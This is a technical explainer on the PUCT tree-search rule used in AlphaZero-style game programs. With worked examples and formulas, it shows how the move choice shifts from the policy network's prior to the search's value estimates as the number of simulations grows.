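# How the PUCT selection rule shifts control from learned prior to value estimate as search budget grows

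## What a PUCT search computes and what the two networks supply

PUCT is a rule for choosing which move to examine next in a tree search. Game-playing programs in the AlphaZero family, which began with Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, use it to look ahead. These programs have two learned components. The policy network takes a position and, before any search, gives each legal move a probability called the policy prior, written P(a) for a move a. The value network takes a position and predicts the final outcome. The program combines the two in a search of limited length and then plays a move.

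Anyone who has to predict or correct such a system's play needs to know which network determines the move, and that depends on how long the search runs. With no search, the program can only play the move with the highest prior. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played this way and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. (A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.) Both versions used the same network, so the search must have chosen moves other than the highest-prior ones in positions that mattered. The two ratings don't show how much search this took or on which moves it happened.

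### The tree and one simulation

The root of the search tree is the current board position, and each branch is a legal move leading to the next position. For every move, the program keeps three numbers: the policy prior P(a); the visit count n(a), which is how many times the search has gone through the move; and the search value Q(a), which is the average of all evaluations that came back through it. N is the sum of the visit counts over all moves at one position.

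One pass through the tree is called a simulation. The *Alphazero Primer* from the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) describes its stages. The program starts at the root and repeatedly follows the move with the highest PUCT score until it reaches a position it has not evaluated. It then runs the network on that position. The policy output gives the priors for the moves there, and the value output gives an evaluation, which is replaced by the actual result if the game has ended. Finally, the program goes back up the path, adding one to each move's visit count and updating its average value with the evaluation. In a two-player game, the evaluation's sign flips at each level because what is good for one side is bad for the other, so the same rule also selects the opponent's replies. The search budget is the number of simulations the program may run before it plays. In its training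 games, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

The policy network computes P(a) once, when the search adds a position to the tree, and P(a) stays fixed after that. The value network supplies a new evaluation in almost every simulation. After one visit, Q(a) is the value network's output for the position that move a leads to, and by 500 visits it is the average of 500 evaluations, most of them of positions further down the tree.

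The first AlphaGo, described in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), used two separate networks and averaged the value network's output with the result of a fast playout to the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero uses no playouts. Its single network has a policy head, trained on the program's own searches, and a value head, trained on the results of its games. For AlphaGo Zero and its successors, "value network" means the value head.

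When the budget runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most visits, even if another move has a higher search value. Silver and colleagues preferred the visit count for AlphaGo because it is less sensitive to outliers. A move with three visits can easily have a misleadingly high average value. The match version of AlphaGo kept searching if the most visited move and the highest-valued move were different. For the first 30 moves of its training games, AlphaGo Zero instead chose moves at random, with probabilities proportional to their visit counts, to get a variety of positions.

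*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) notes that when the move is chosen by visit count, the search values affect the choice only indirectly, by influencing which moves get visited. If the search finds a strong continuation late, the move's average value may rise at once, but its visit count needs many more simulations to catch up.

Anyone diagnosing a single position should therefore separately log the prior, the value network's output for each successor, the search value and the share of visits. Silver and colleagues displayed all four separately for one position from an informal game between AlphaGo and the European champion Fan Hui.

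### The selection rule

At each position on the way down, the program takes the move with the highest score, where the score of move a is

Q(a) + c P(a) sqrt(N) / (1 + n(a))

The first term summarizes the search's results for the move so far. The second is the exploration bonus, which is proportional to the prior, so at equal visit counts a move with a prior of 0.40 gets twenty times the bonus of a move with a prior of 0.02. Dividing by 1 + n(a) makes the bonus shrink as the move collects visits. With N held fixed, the first visit halves the bonus and 99 visits cut it to a hundredth. In practice N grows with every simulation that passes through the position, so the factor sqrt(N) slowly raises a move's bonus while the search visits other moves.

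The exploration constant, c, scales the whole bonus relative to the search value, which in these programs usually runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. No theory determines c, and the AlphaGo Zero team used an automatic optimiser to tune its search parameters for strength in self-play.

Suppose a position has two legal moves, A with a prior of 0.8 and B with a prior of 0.2, and c is 1. Every evaluation backed up through A is 0.10 and every evaluation backed up through B is 0.30, so the value network rates B higher throughout. An unvisited move has a value of 0, as in AlphaGo Zero. At the first simulation N is 0, so both scores are 0, and the tie goes to A because it has the higher prior.

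| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | A |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.28 | A |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.35 | A |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.40 | A |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.45 | B |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.54 | B |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.48 | B |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.44 | A |

The first five simulations all visit A. Each visit shrinks A's bonus, while B's score rises because sqrt(N) grows. The sixth simulation visits B and returns a higher value, so the next two visit B as well. By then B's bonus has shrunk so much that A's score is higher again. A program that stopped after eight simulations would play A, which has five visits to B's three, even though B's search value is three times as high.

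From the sixth simulation on, the highest-scoring move changes and the scores stay fairly close together. This is typical, because the program always visits the move with the highest score, and the visit lowers that move's bonus. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) plots the scores in such a search, and they approach each other as the search proceeds.

The AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero papers state, in nearly the same words, that the search at first prefers moves with a high prior and few visits, and asymptotically prefers moves with a high search value. In the formula, the bonus for a move that keeps a steady share of the visits falls roughly as 1 / sqrt(N), because n(a) grows in step with N. Differences in search value do not shrink this way, so they eventually outweigh the bonus.

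The sentence is true but omits what a user most needs, the number of simulations. "Asymptotically" may mean fifty simulations in one position and fifty thousand in another. The sentence also doesn't cover the case where two moves have the same search value. Only the bonuses then separate them, and the rule keeps their visits roughly in proportion to the policy network's priors, however long the search runs.

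### Where the rule came from

PUCT descends from work on the bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a number of plays among slot machines with unknown average payoffs. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a policy called UCB1. It plays the machine with the highest sum of its average reward so far and sqrt(2 ln N / n(a)), where N counts all plays and n(a) the plays of that machine. The second term reflects the width of a confidence interval and is large for a machine with few plays. If a machine's true average is D below the best, UCB1 plays it at most about 8 ln N / D² times on average, plus a small constant. UCB1 has no prior, so it treats all machines alike at the start.

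Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006) introduced UCT in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. The algorithm runs a separate UCB1 bandit at every position in a search tree. The payoffs at a position drift because the moves chosen below it change as the search proceeds, and the original analysis of UCB1 did not allow for drift. Kocsis and Szepesvári extended that analysis and proved that the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root goes to zero as the number of simulations grows. UCT never stops exploring any move, since each move's visits grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the total visits to the position.

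That thoroughness takes many trials in Go, where a typical position has some 250 legal moves. *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context* (Rosin, 2009) uses Go as the motivating example for an algorithm that starts from a prediction. A predictor gives each option a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The algorithm, PUCB (for "predictor + UCB"), keeps a confidence term much like UCB1's but subtracts a penalty of (2 / weight) × sqrt(ln N / N), where N is the total number of trials. After a thousand trials, the penalty is about 0.33 for an option of weight 0.5 and about 17 for one of weight 0.01, which is more than any payoff could make up if payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After a million trials, the penalties are about 0.015 and 0.74. They shrink as N grows, even for options the search never tries. Rosin proved a bound on the losses, which loosens as the weight on the best option falls, and another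 on how many options the algorithm tries.

Silver and colleagues called AlphaGo's rule a variant of "the PUCT algorithm" and cited Rosin for it, but the formulas differ. AlphaGo's prior multiplies a bonus, whereas Rosin's weight sets a penalty. AlphaGo's rule also differs from UCT with a prior attached, because it omits the logarithm and puts the move's visit count outside the square root. The second change makes the bonus shrink faster as a move is visited. With the total visit count N fixed, quadrupling a move's visits halves its bonus under UCT and cuts it to about a quarter under AlphaGo's rule.

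Practitioners noticed. In March 2018 Sheppard (2018), in *PUCT formula*, a thread on the computer-go mailing list, asked which formula AlphaGo Zero actually used, since the published one did not match the paper it cited. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the Go engine Leela Zero, had tried both Rosin's formula and DeepMind's and found little meaningful difference in strength after tuning. Pascutto did recall one difference in kind: DeepMind's formula scales exploration by the prior forever, while Rosin's prior term dies away. (In DeepMind's formula the bonus as a whole still shrinks for a move that keeps its share of visits.)

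Martin Müller, a computer Go researcher, reported that a colleague, Chenjun Xiao, had tried an additive term like Rosin's without success, then a UCT-like form with the decay under the square root, which worked well. Xiao had never tried AlphaGo's faster decay. Müller had not read any systematic comparison of such formulas, or any principled argument for one of them, and thought the best choice must depend on the quality of the prior knowledge. Pascutto joked about a copying mistake, but Sheppard found the same formula in the AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers and adopted it as published. Sheppard guessed that the faster decay keeps a short search, of 800 simulations say, from using all its simulations on the first move it favours. That is plausible, but nobody in the thread had tested it. Pascutto's result is an informal report about Go programs and came after tuning, so it doesn't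 justify swapping formulas while keeping the old c.

"PUCT" is also the name of an earlier, different algorithm. *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees with Polynomial Exploration* (Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud, 2013) used it for Polynomial Upper Confidence Trees, an algorithm for problems with infinitely many possible actions. That algorithm has no prior, adds new actions to the tree gradually as visits accumulate, and has a proof of convergence. A reader who looks up "PUCT" to learn what the AlphaZero rule guarantees can easily find this proof, which doesn't cover that rule.

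In *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Weichart (2025) still describes the origin of AlphaGo's rule as empirical and notes that a complete proof of its link to Rosin's algorithm never appeared. Grill and colleagues justified the rule only after it was introduced, by showing that its visit counts approximately solve an optimisation problem that weighs search value against closeness to the prior.

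## Calculating when a higher-valued move overtakes a higher-prior move

The point at which a higher-valued move overtakes a higher-prior one in a PUCT search depends on the priors, the search values and c. It is easy to calculate by hand for a small position.

Take a position with three legal moves and c = 1.25.

| Move | Prior | Search value | c × prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.875 |
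| B | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.3125 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.0625 |

The policy network ranks the moves in the reverse order of their values. Values range from −1 to 1, so C's lead of 0.20 over A equals ten percentage points of winning probability in a game without draws. The main simplification is that each move's search value stays fixed from its first visit onwards. Before that visit, the rule uses a first-play value of 0, as does the AlphaZero code quoted in the blog post *What the FPU?* (2024).

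The constant comes from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced AlphaZero's successor MuZero. MuZero's rule also adds a slowly growing logarithmic term to c. At 100 visits the term is about 0.005, so the example omits it.

In the earlier two-move example, N was the sum of the moves' visits, so every bonus was 0 at the first simulation. The example in this section instead uses the definition in the Lc0 primer, where N is the number of visits to the position itself, including the visit on which the network evaluated it. N therefore starts at 1, and the first choice already follows the prior.

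### The first thirty visits

| N before the choice | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.313 | 0.063 | A |
| 2 | 0.719 | 0.442 | 0.088 | A |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.541 | 0.108 | A |
| 4 | 0.538 | 0.625 | 0.125 | B |
| 5 | 0.589 | 0.499 | 0.140 | A |
| 6 | 0.529 | 0.533 | 0.153 | B |
| ... | | | | |
| 28 | 0.332 | 0.334 | 0.331 | B |
| 29 | 0.336 | 0.318 | 0.337 | C |
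| 30 | 0.340 | 0.321 | 0.471 | C |

The first three simulations go to A. By then N is 4, and A's bonus has fallen to 0.875 × 2 / 4, or about 0.44. B has no visits, so its bonus has doubled from 0.3125 to 0.625. The fourth simulation goes to B, even though B's value estimate is still 0.

A and B then share the next 24 simulations, with A getting about twice as many as B, and their scores fall from around 0.55 to 0.33. C's score is only its bonus, 0.0625 × sqrt(N), which keeps rising because C has no visits to reduce it. At N = 29 it passes A's score by a thousandth, so C gets its first visit on the 29th simulation (the position's thirtieth visit, counting the initial evaluation). C was bound to get a visit eventually, because a bonus that grows with sqrt(N) must overtake scores that don't. *Dense Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in a Unified Geometry State* (2026) sketches a proof that every move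 with a positive prior keeps getting visits if the search never ends.

The evaluation returns 0.30. This raises C's score to 0.471, and the search selects C for the next five simulations as well. C has the highest search value of the three from its first visit onwards, but after that visit A still leads it by 19 visits to 1. A program that plays the most visited move would therefore play A, the move with the lowest search value, if the search stopped anywhere between the 29th and the 95th simulation. If we continue the steps by hand, A and C first draw level after 96 simulations, with 39 visits each, and C goes ahead for good on the 99th. After 100 simulations the counts are 40 for A, 18 for B and 42 for C.

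### The balance condition

Stepping through a search gets tedious beyond a hundred simulations, and there is a shortcut. The scores stay close together, as they did in the two-move search, and once the search has visited every move a few times they all lie near a common level, L:

Q(a) + c P(a) sqrt(N) / (1 + n(a)) ≈ L

Solving for the visits gives the balance condition:

1 + n(a) ≈ c P(a) sqrt(N) / (L − Q(a))

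The visits must add up to the total, which fixes L. For large N, one can ignore the extra 1 and require the shares n(a) / N to add up to 100 percent. Grill and colleagues derived the same condition as the solution to their optimisation problem and proved that PUCT's visit counts follow it. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) restates this result in its survey of search policies.

With more than two moves, L has no simple formula, but it is easy to find numerically. Grill and colleagues show that L lies between the largest value of Q(a) + c P(a) / sqrt(N) and the highest Q(a) plus c / sqrt(N), though their version of the bounds uses slightly different counts. For the example at N = 100, those limits are 0.306 and 0.425. The sum of the shares falls as L rises, so a dozen rounds of bisection between the limits are enough to find L.

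| N | Common level L | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.526 | 65% | 26% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.315 | 41% | 19% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.302 | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 0.301 | 4% | 2% | 94% |

The balance condition divides each move's prior by the distance of its value below the common level. At N = 10 the level is far above all three search values. A is 0.43 below it and C is 0.23 below it, so the distances differ by a factor of less than two, while the priors differ by a factor of 14. A therefore gets far more visits. As N grows, the bonuses shrink and the level falls towards 0.30, the highest search value, but can't go below it. C's distance becomes tiny while A's stays near 0.20. At N = 1,000 the distances differ by a factor of about 80, far more than the priors do. A and C have equal visits when the ratio of their distances equals the ratio of their priors.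 This happens at a level of about 0.315, which the search reaches at N = 100.

The table agrees with the hand count to within two percentage points at N = 100, but not at N = 10, where the simulations go 7 to A, 3 to B and none to C, while the table gives C a 9 percent share. The condition holds only for moves that the search has already visited, because the search gives an unvisited move the first-play value instead of its real one. At N = 30 the condition would give C about five visits, but the search has made only one. C's run of six consecutive visits makes up that shortfall.

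The results for small budgets also depend on how visits are counted. Grill and colleagues add one imaginary visit to every move, which changes the first row to 63, 26 and 11 percent. The logarithmic term in MuZero's rule matters only at large budgets. At 10,000 visits it raises c from 1.25 to about 1.66, which changes the last row to 6, 3 and 91 percent.

### The crossover budget for two moves

With only two moves in contention, the level drops out and leaves a formula short enough to use on a log file. Call the move with the higher prior 1 and the move with the higher search value 2. When they are level, each has about N / 2 visits, so their bonuses are 2 c P1 / sqrt(N) and 2 c P2 / sqrt(N). Their scores are nearly equal as well, which means that the difference between the bonuses must equal the value gap:

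2 c (P1 − P2) / sqrt(N) ≈ value gap

The crossover budget is therefore

N ≈ (2 c (P1 − P2) / value gap)²

The program plays the move with the higher search value only if the search exceeds that number of visits. Otherwise, it plays the move the policy network prefers. If the same move has both the higher prior and the higher value, it leads throughout the search.

For priors of 0.8 and 0.2 and c = 1.25, the crossover takes about 225 visits with a value gap of 0.1 and about 5,600 with a gap of 0.02. Because the formula squares the ratio of c to the gap, halving the gap or doubling c quadruples the number of visits needed. For the two-move search worked through earlier, which used the same priors, c = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the formula predicts a crossover at 36 visits. This matches the result of continuing that search by hand, where the moves are level for the last time after 36 simulations,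 with 18 visits each.

The crossover formula depends on the priors only through their difference. For a value gap of 0.1, cutting the better move's prior from 0.2 to 0.01 and raising the other's to 0.99 only moves the crossover from 225 visits to about 600. A very low prior therefore does little to delay a move once the search has an accurate estimate of its value. However, the formula assumes the search has visited both moves, and the wait for a first visit can be longer than the crossover budget.

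The search budget N is usually fixed, so it is more useful to calculate the smallest value gap that can change the move within that budget. Rearranging the formula gives a gap of 1.5 / sqrt(N) for priors of 0.8 and 0.2 and c = 1.25.

| Visits | Smallest gap that changes the move |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.27 |
| 128 | 0.13 |
| 800 | 0.053 |
| 1,600 | 0.038 |

All four budgets have been used in practice. AlphaGo Zero used the largest in its training games, and AlphaZero and MuZero both used 800 simulations for board games. The two smaller budgets come from Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026). *Finding the Time to Think* describes a small network they trained to decide how long an AlphaZero-style planner should search when the game's clock keeps running. In their fast version of the board game Hex, the planner could run 2, 8, 32 or 128 simulations, and it played better with more. If the planner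 used the constants above, then even with 128 simulations the value estimate could overrule a prior of 0.8 only if the gap in value were at least 0.13, or between six and seven percentage points of winning probability. That is a large difference between the two best moves in a balanced position.

The search budget equals N only at the root, and a position further down gets only the simulations that pass through it. If an 800-simulation search spends 5 percent of its budget on one move, the search for the opponent's reply gets about 40 visits. With that many visits, the smallest value gap that can change the most visited reply is 0.24. The value estimates can therefore determine which move the search favors at the root, while two moves later the choice depends mostly on the prior.

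Published tests of PUCT rarely examine directly what happens when the prior favors the worse move. Weichart ran it on slot-machine problems with two options, whose average payoffs differed by 0.1 or 0.005, for 400,000 trials each. The prior on the better option was either 0.5 or 0.8, so it never favored the worse option and there was no crossover to observe. With a prior of 0.8 on the worse option, a gap of 0.005 and c = 1.25, the formula puts the crossover at 90,000 trials, within the length of these runs, although random payoffs would blur it.

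### Other moves in the same position

For A and C in the three-move example, the two-move formula gives (2 × 1.25 × 0.65 / 0.20)², or about 66 visits. The real crossover comes at about 100. B causes the difference. It takes 19 percent of the visits, which leaves A and C with about 41 percent each when they draw level, and a move with a smaller share keeps a larger bonus. If each of the two moves has a share s at the crossover, the formula becomes

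N ≈ (c (P1 − P2) / (s × value gap))²

With s = 0.5 this reduces to the earlier two-move formula, and with s = 0.41 it gives the right answer for the example. In a position with thirty legal moves, the two leading moves might each hold only 20 percent of the visits, which makes the crossover budget about six times what the two-move formula gives.

B never overtakes A in the three-move position, although its search value is 0.05 higher and the two-move formula puts their crossover at 506 visits. Their visit counts would be equal only if the common level fell to 0.178, and C's value keeps it above 0.30. A's value is 0.20 below 0.30 and B's is 0.15 below, a difference too small to make up for A's prior, which is nearly three times B's. At 10,000 total visits, A has about 436 and B about 207, and the ratio stays close to two to one from then on.

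This happens to every move except the best. Its visits settle near c P(a) sqrt(N) divided by the gap between its value and the highest search value. So a long search reliably puts the highest-valued move first, but the order of the remaining moves can still reflect the policy network. Here, anyone who takes the second most visited move to be the second best would wrongly pick A over B at any budget. The crossover budget is meaningful for the highest-valued move and whichever move leads it in visits, but for other pairs one has to check the common level first.

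### Moves with equal search values

The balance condition also explains why moves with equal search values keep their visits in proportion to their priors. L − Q(a) is then the same for every move, so 1 + n(a) is proportional to P(a), and each move's share of the visits does not depend on N. If all three moves in the example have a value of 0.10, they receive 70, 25 and 5 percent of the visits at both 100 and 10,000 visits, apart from rounding to whole visits and the delay before C's first one. The bonuses shrink as the search goes on, but by the same factor for every move, so the priors still determine the shares.

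The choice in such a position can still matter. If the value network rates five moves as equally winning but one of them gives up the win, the search can distinguish that move from the others only by reaching positions where the evaluations differ.

Two moves rarely have exactly equal values, but a value gap well below the crossover threshold has nearly the same effect. With priors of 0.8 and 0.2, a gap of 0.02 and 800 visits, the balance condition gives the higher-valued move 29 percent of the visits. This is nine percentage points above its prior, but the program still plays the other move.

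### Search values that change during the search

The results so far assume fixed search values, but a real search value is a running average. Each new visit moves it by 1 / n(a) of the difference between the new evaluation and the old average, where n(a) includes the new visit, so the value can change a lot in the first few visits. Suppose C's first evaluation is 0.30, as before, but its second is 0 because the search has found a good reply for the opponent. C's average drops to 0.15 and its score to 0.27, below A's 0.34. The next simulation goes back to A, so C gets two visits in a row instead of the six it got with fixed values.

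The formula's error is larger in the opposite case. Suppose all three moves have a value of 0.10 for the first 800 simulations, so that A has 560 visits, B has 200 and C has 40. Then the search finds a strong continuation after C, and every later evaluation of C returns 0.30. C now has the highest score and receives every simulation, but it still needs 520 more visits to catch A. By then its average value has risen only to 0.286, because the average still includes the 40 early evaluations. The crossover comes at about 1,320 simulations, whereas the crossover formula gives fewer than 100 when applied to the final search values.

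Grill and colleagues expect this lag to hurt most when the budget is small. The lag also means that the formula gives the crossover only for a value gap that existed from early in the search. If the budget is far above the calculated crossover and the move with the higher prior still has more visits, the gap most likely opened late. Recording the search values every hundred simulations or so would show whether it did.

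In MuZero, the gap between two moves can also change while their own averages stay the same. MuZero handles games whose scores have no fixed range, so it rescales every search value to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found anywhere in the tree so far. If those are 2 and 12, two moves worth 8 and 9 have a rescaled gap of 0.1. If the search then finds a line worth 22, the gap falls to 0.05 and the crossover budget quadruples, from 225 visits to 900 with the priors and c used above.

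## How fast the prior's weight falls, and the settings that change it

The ratio c / sqrt(N) appears in both the balance condition and the crossover formula. With a small correction, it is lambda_N, the prior weight from *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*. This weight measures how strongly the prior still influences the visit distribution after N visits to a position. PUCT's visit counts approximately solve an optimisation problem that penalises departing from the prior, and lambda_N sets the size of that penalty.

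### The objective behind the visit counts

Let y(a) be the share of visits that goes to move a. The expected search value is the sum of y(a) Q(a) over all moves, and it would be highest if every visit went to the move with the best search value. The full objective is

sum of y(a) Q(a) − lambda_N × KL(prior, y)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the sum of P(a) ln(P(a) / y(a)). It is zero when the shares match the prior, and it grows without limit as the share of any move with a positive prior approaches zero. The best distribution therefore never drops such a move entirely. The prior weight is

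lambda_N = c sqrt(N) / (number of moves + N)

The three-move position used earlier has priors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and search values of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30. With c = 1.25, lambda_N is 0.121 at 100 visits and 0.039 at 1,000. The table gives scores for three ways of dividing the visits.

| Shares of A, B, C (%) | Expected search value | KL divergence | Objective at 100 visits | Objective at 1,000 visits |
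|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 25, 5 (the prior) | 0.123 | 0 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| 40, 18, 42 | 0.193 | 0.37 | 0.148 | 0.179 |
| 14, 6, 80 | 0.263 | 1.34 | 0.100 | 0.210 |

At 100 visits, giving C 80 percent of them increases the value by less than it increases the penalty, so the middle row scores best. At 1,000 visits, the penalty is only a third as large, so the last row scores best.

The distribution that maximises the objective has a closed form:

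y(a) = lambda_N P(a) / (L − Q(a))

This is the same balance condition, with L as the common level. Using the exact lambda_N, the condition gives shares of 39.6, 18.4 and 42.0 percent at 100 visits, almost the same as the hand count.

Grill and colleagues proved two propositions about PUCT's individual choices, with one imaginary visit added to each move's count. First, PUCT always picks the move for which a small increase in visits would raise the objective fastest. Second, the picked move's current share of visits is never above its share in the distribution that maximizes the objective. The second holds because both sets of shares add up to 1, so at least one move must be at or below its target share, and the PUCT score always ranks such a move first.

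If the target distribution stays fixed, then after N visits no move's share of visits differs from its target by more than (number of moves − 1) / (number of moves + N). With 30 legal moves, that is 36 percentage points after 50 visits and 3.5 points after 800. In a real search the target does change, because the prior's weight changes with every visit and the search values usually change too. The bound is still a good guide late in a search, once the search values have settled, but it may not hold just after a move's value has jumped.

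### Which value differences the prior still settles

Once N is much larger than the number of moves, lambda_N is close to c / sqrt(N). The two-move crossover formula then simplifies to 2 (P1 − P2) lambda_N, which is the smallest value gap that can change the move. This threshold equals lambda_N if the two priors differ by 0.5, and a tenth of lambda_N if they differ by 0.05. It can never exceed 2 lambda_N.

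As a rule of thumb, the prior still determines the choice between actions whose values differ by less than about c / sqrt(N), unless their priors are nearly equal. With c fixed at 1.25, this limit is 0.044 at 800 visits, 0.0125 at 10,000 and 0.00125 at a million.

Under the exact formula, lambda_N rises until N equals the number of moves, then falls. With 30 moves and c = 1.25, it climbs from 0.040 at the first visit to 0.114 at the thirtieth. In a Go position with 250 moves, it peaks at 250 visits, where it is half of c / sqrt(N).

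The early choices follow the prior closely, as the three-move example showed, even though lambda_N is still rising. The imaginary visits cause this initial rise. While they outnumber the real visits, the computed shares are nearly equal whatever the search does, and most moves still have a first-play value instead of a search value. So lambda_N is a useful measure only when the real visits clearly outnumber the moves.

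Many positions below the root never reach that point. Cazenave's *Generation and Evaluation of Exploration Terms for Monte Carlo Tree Search* found that, in Go searches of 256 simulations, about 49 percent of visits went to positions with a visit count of four or less (including the initial evaluation).

### How many visits the worse moves keep

As the three-move example showed, a worse move's visits keep growing in proportion to sqrt(N) under PUCT. Other selection rules cut them more sharply. Grill and colleagues analysed a version of UCT with a prior, whose bonus is

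c sqrt(P(a) ln N / (1 + n(a)))

If we set this bonus equal to the gap between the best move's value and a worse move's value, we find that the worse move gets about c² P(a) ln N / gap² visits, which grows only with the logarithm of N. The table shows how many visits move A, which has a high prior and a low value, would receive in the three-move position. The constant is 1.25 for PUCT and the square root of 2 for the UCT rule, the values Weichart used in bandit tests.

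| Total visits | Visits to A under PUCT | Visits to A under prior-weighted UCT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 137 | 181 |
| 10,000 | 436 | 293 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,374 | 478 |

The prior's weight falls at nearly the same rate in UCT and PUCT, as 1 / sqrt(N) apart from a logarithmic factor. The rules differ because PUCT's penalty becomes infinite as a move's share of visits goes to zero, while the penalty that UCT corresponds to stays finite. PUCT therefore has to keep visiting moves long after it has found them to be worse.

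Control shifts to the value estimate sooner under PUCT than under the UCT rule. With priors of 0.8 and 0.2 and the same two constants, the smallest value gap that changes the most visited move at 800 visits is 0.053 under PUCT and 0.082 under the UCT rule. At a million visits, the gaps are 0.0015 and 0.0033. The UCT rule takes longer to reach the crossover but wastes fewer visits after it.

Reversing the two arguments of the KL divergence makes the best visit shares proportional to P(a) exp(Q(a) / lambda_N). A worse move's share then falls exponentially as lambda_N shrinks, much faster than under PUCT. At 1,000 total visits, move A would hold a 7 percent share, half its share under PUCT, and at 10,000 it would hold about one in 600,000.

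Cazenave looked for better decay rates by generating 99,571 formulas and checking how often a short search with each one chose the same move as a PUCT search of 2,048 simulations. The ten best root formulas each matched the long search's move about 80 percent of the time, and one of them was PUCT's own bonus. Another of the ten replaces sqrt(N) with the fourth root of N, so the prior's weight falls as N to the power −3/4.

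Cazenave then played 800 games at each of four budgets with the fourth-root bonus at the root and ordinary PUCT everywhere else. This version won 53.1, 52.0 and 53.4 percent against standard PUCT at 128, 256 and 512 simulations, but only 47.5 percent at 1,024. The standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so none of these results is clearly different from 50 percent. When the same bonus applied at every position in the tree, it won 44.4 percent at 128 simulations, a clear loss. At these budgets, the decay rate at the root hardly affects playing strength, and the rate deeper in the tree matters more.

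### Letting the bonus depend on the spread of evaluations

All of these rules give two moves with the same prior and visit count the same bonus, even if one has returned nearly identical evaluations and the other has swung between winning and losing. A steady average needs less checking. Bandit researchers had rules that take this into account, but these rules had no place for a prior, and Weichart worked out a method, Inverse-RPO, for adding one. (RPO stands for regularised policy optimisation, the kind of problem that Grill and colleagues connected to PUCT.)

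The method runs their argument backwards. It starts with a bonus that has no prior and splits it into a factor that depends only on N and a function h of the move's share of visits. It then finds the penalty whose slope is −h, rewrites that penalty to measure distance from the prior, and differentiates the new objective to get a selection rule. In practice, the last two steps replace h(share) with h(share / prior). For UCB1, this gives the prior-weighted UCT rule above.

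Weichart applied it to UCB-V, a bandit rule that uses the variance of the payoffs, and obtained two selection rules. The one closer to PUCT, called PUCT-V, has the bonus

c1 P(a) s(a) sqrt(N) / (1 + n(a)) + c2 P(a) ln N / (1 + n(a))

where s(a) is the standard deviation of the evaluations backed up through the move, c1 is the square root of 2 and c2 is 3. The first term is PUCT's bonus scaled by the spread. The second doesn't depend on the spread and fades faster as N grows.

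If every move's evaluations have a standard deviation of 0.2, PUCT-V gives the prior more weight than PUCT with c = 1.25 does in a very short search, and less in a long one. The combined prior weight of PUCT-V's two terms is about 0.23 at 64 visits, 0.035 at 800 and 0.0003 at a million. For PUCT, the weights are 0.16, 0.044 and 0.00125.

Weichart compared the rules in four settings:

- On two-option slot-machine problems, PUCT-V lost less reward than PUCT in all three combinations of gap and variance, with the clearest advantage when the gap was small.
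- On artificial trees searched with 1,000 simulations, both variance-aware rules did better than the rules they were built from. When the prior was uniform, their advantage grew with the depth and width of the tree.
- On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, networks trained with PUCT-V scored higher than networks trained with PUCT on Asterix and Seaquest, which involve chance. On the deterministic games the two were about equal.
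- In Animal Shogi, a small relative of shogi, training with PUCT-V led to a 75 percent win rate against a reference program, compared with 55 percent for PUCT. The three PUCT-V runs ranged from 60 to 86 percent.

These results favour the new rules but give little evidence of how they handle a misleading prior. In the artificial trees, Weichart computed the priors from the true values of the moves, so a prior was either uninformative or helpful. The MinAtar test measured the policy network playing without search. It shows that PUCT-V can produce better training data at 64 simulations per move, but not whether it can correct a bad prior during play.

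A similar idea worked in KataGo, an open-source Go engine, but failed in CrazyAra, an engine for chess and the chess variant crazyhouse. KataGo multiplies its exploration bonus by the standard deviation of the evaluations, as Růžička (2023) describes in *Utilizing Variance and Uncertainty in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. When Růžička tried this in CrazyAra, the modified engine was much weaker than the original, with relative Elo ratings between −217 and −1,079. A milder version, which added half the variance to each move's score, came much closer to the original but never beat it, and it tended to fall further behind as the search grew from 200 to 800 positions.

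A smaller prior weight may explain the worst results. Růžička found a typical variance of about 0.05, or a standard deviation of 0.22. Multiplying the bonus by that standard deviation effectively cuts CrazyAra's c from 2.5 to about 0.56 and every crossover budget to a twentieth. The change therefore made the bonus depend on variance and also made the engine stop relying on its prior far earlier on average, and the test can't separate the two effects. Růžička tried extra multipliers, but only up to 2, and restoring the average bonus would have taken about 4.5. If a new move's variance starts at zero, multiplication also removes its bonus completely until the second visit.

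### An exploration constant that grows

The figures for a million visits above assume a constant c. In AlphaZero and MuZero, c grows with the number of visits to the position:

c = ln((1 + N + 19,652) / 19,652) + starting value

MuZero's starting value is 1.25. The logarithm adds only 0.04 at 800 visits but almost 4 at a million.

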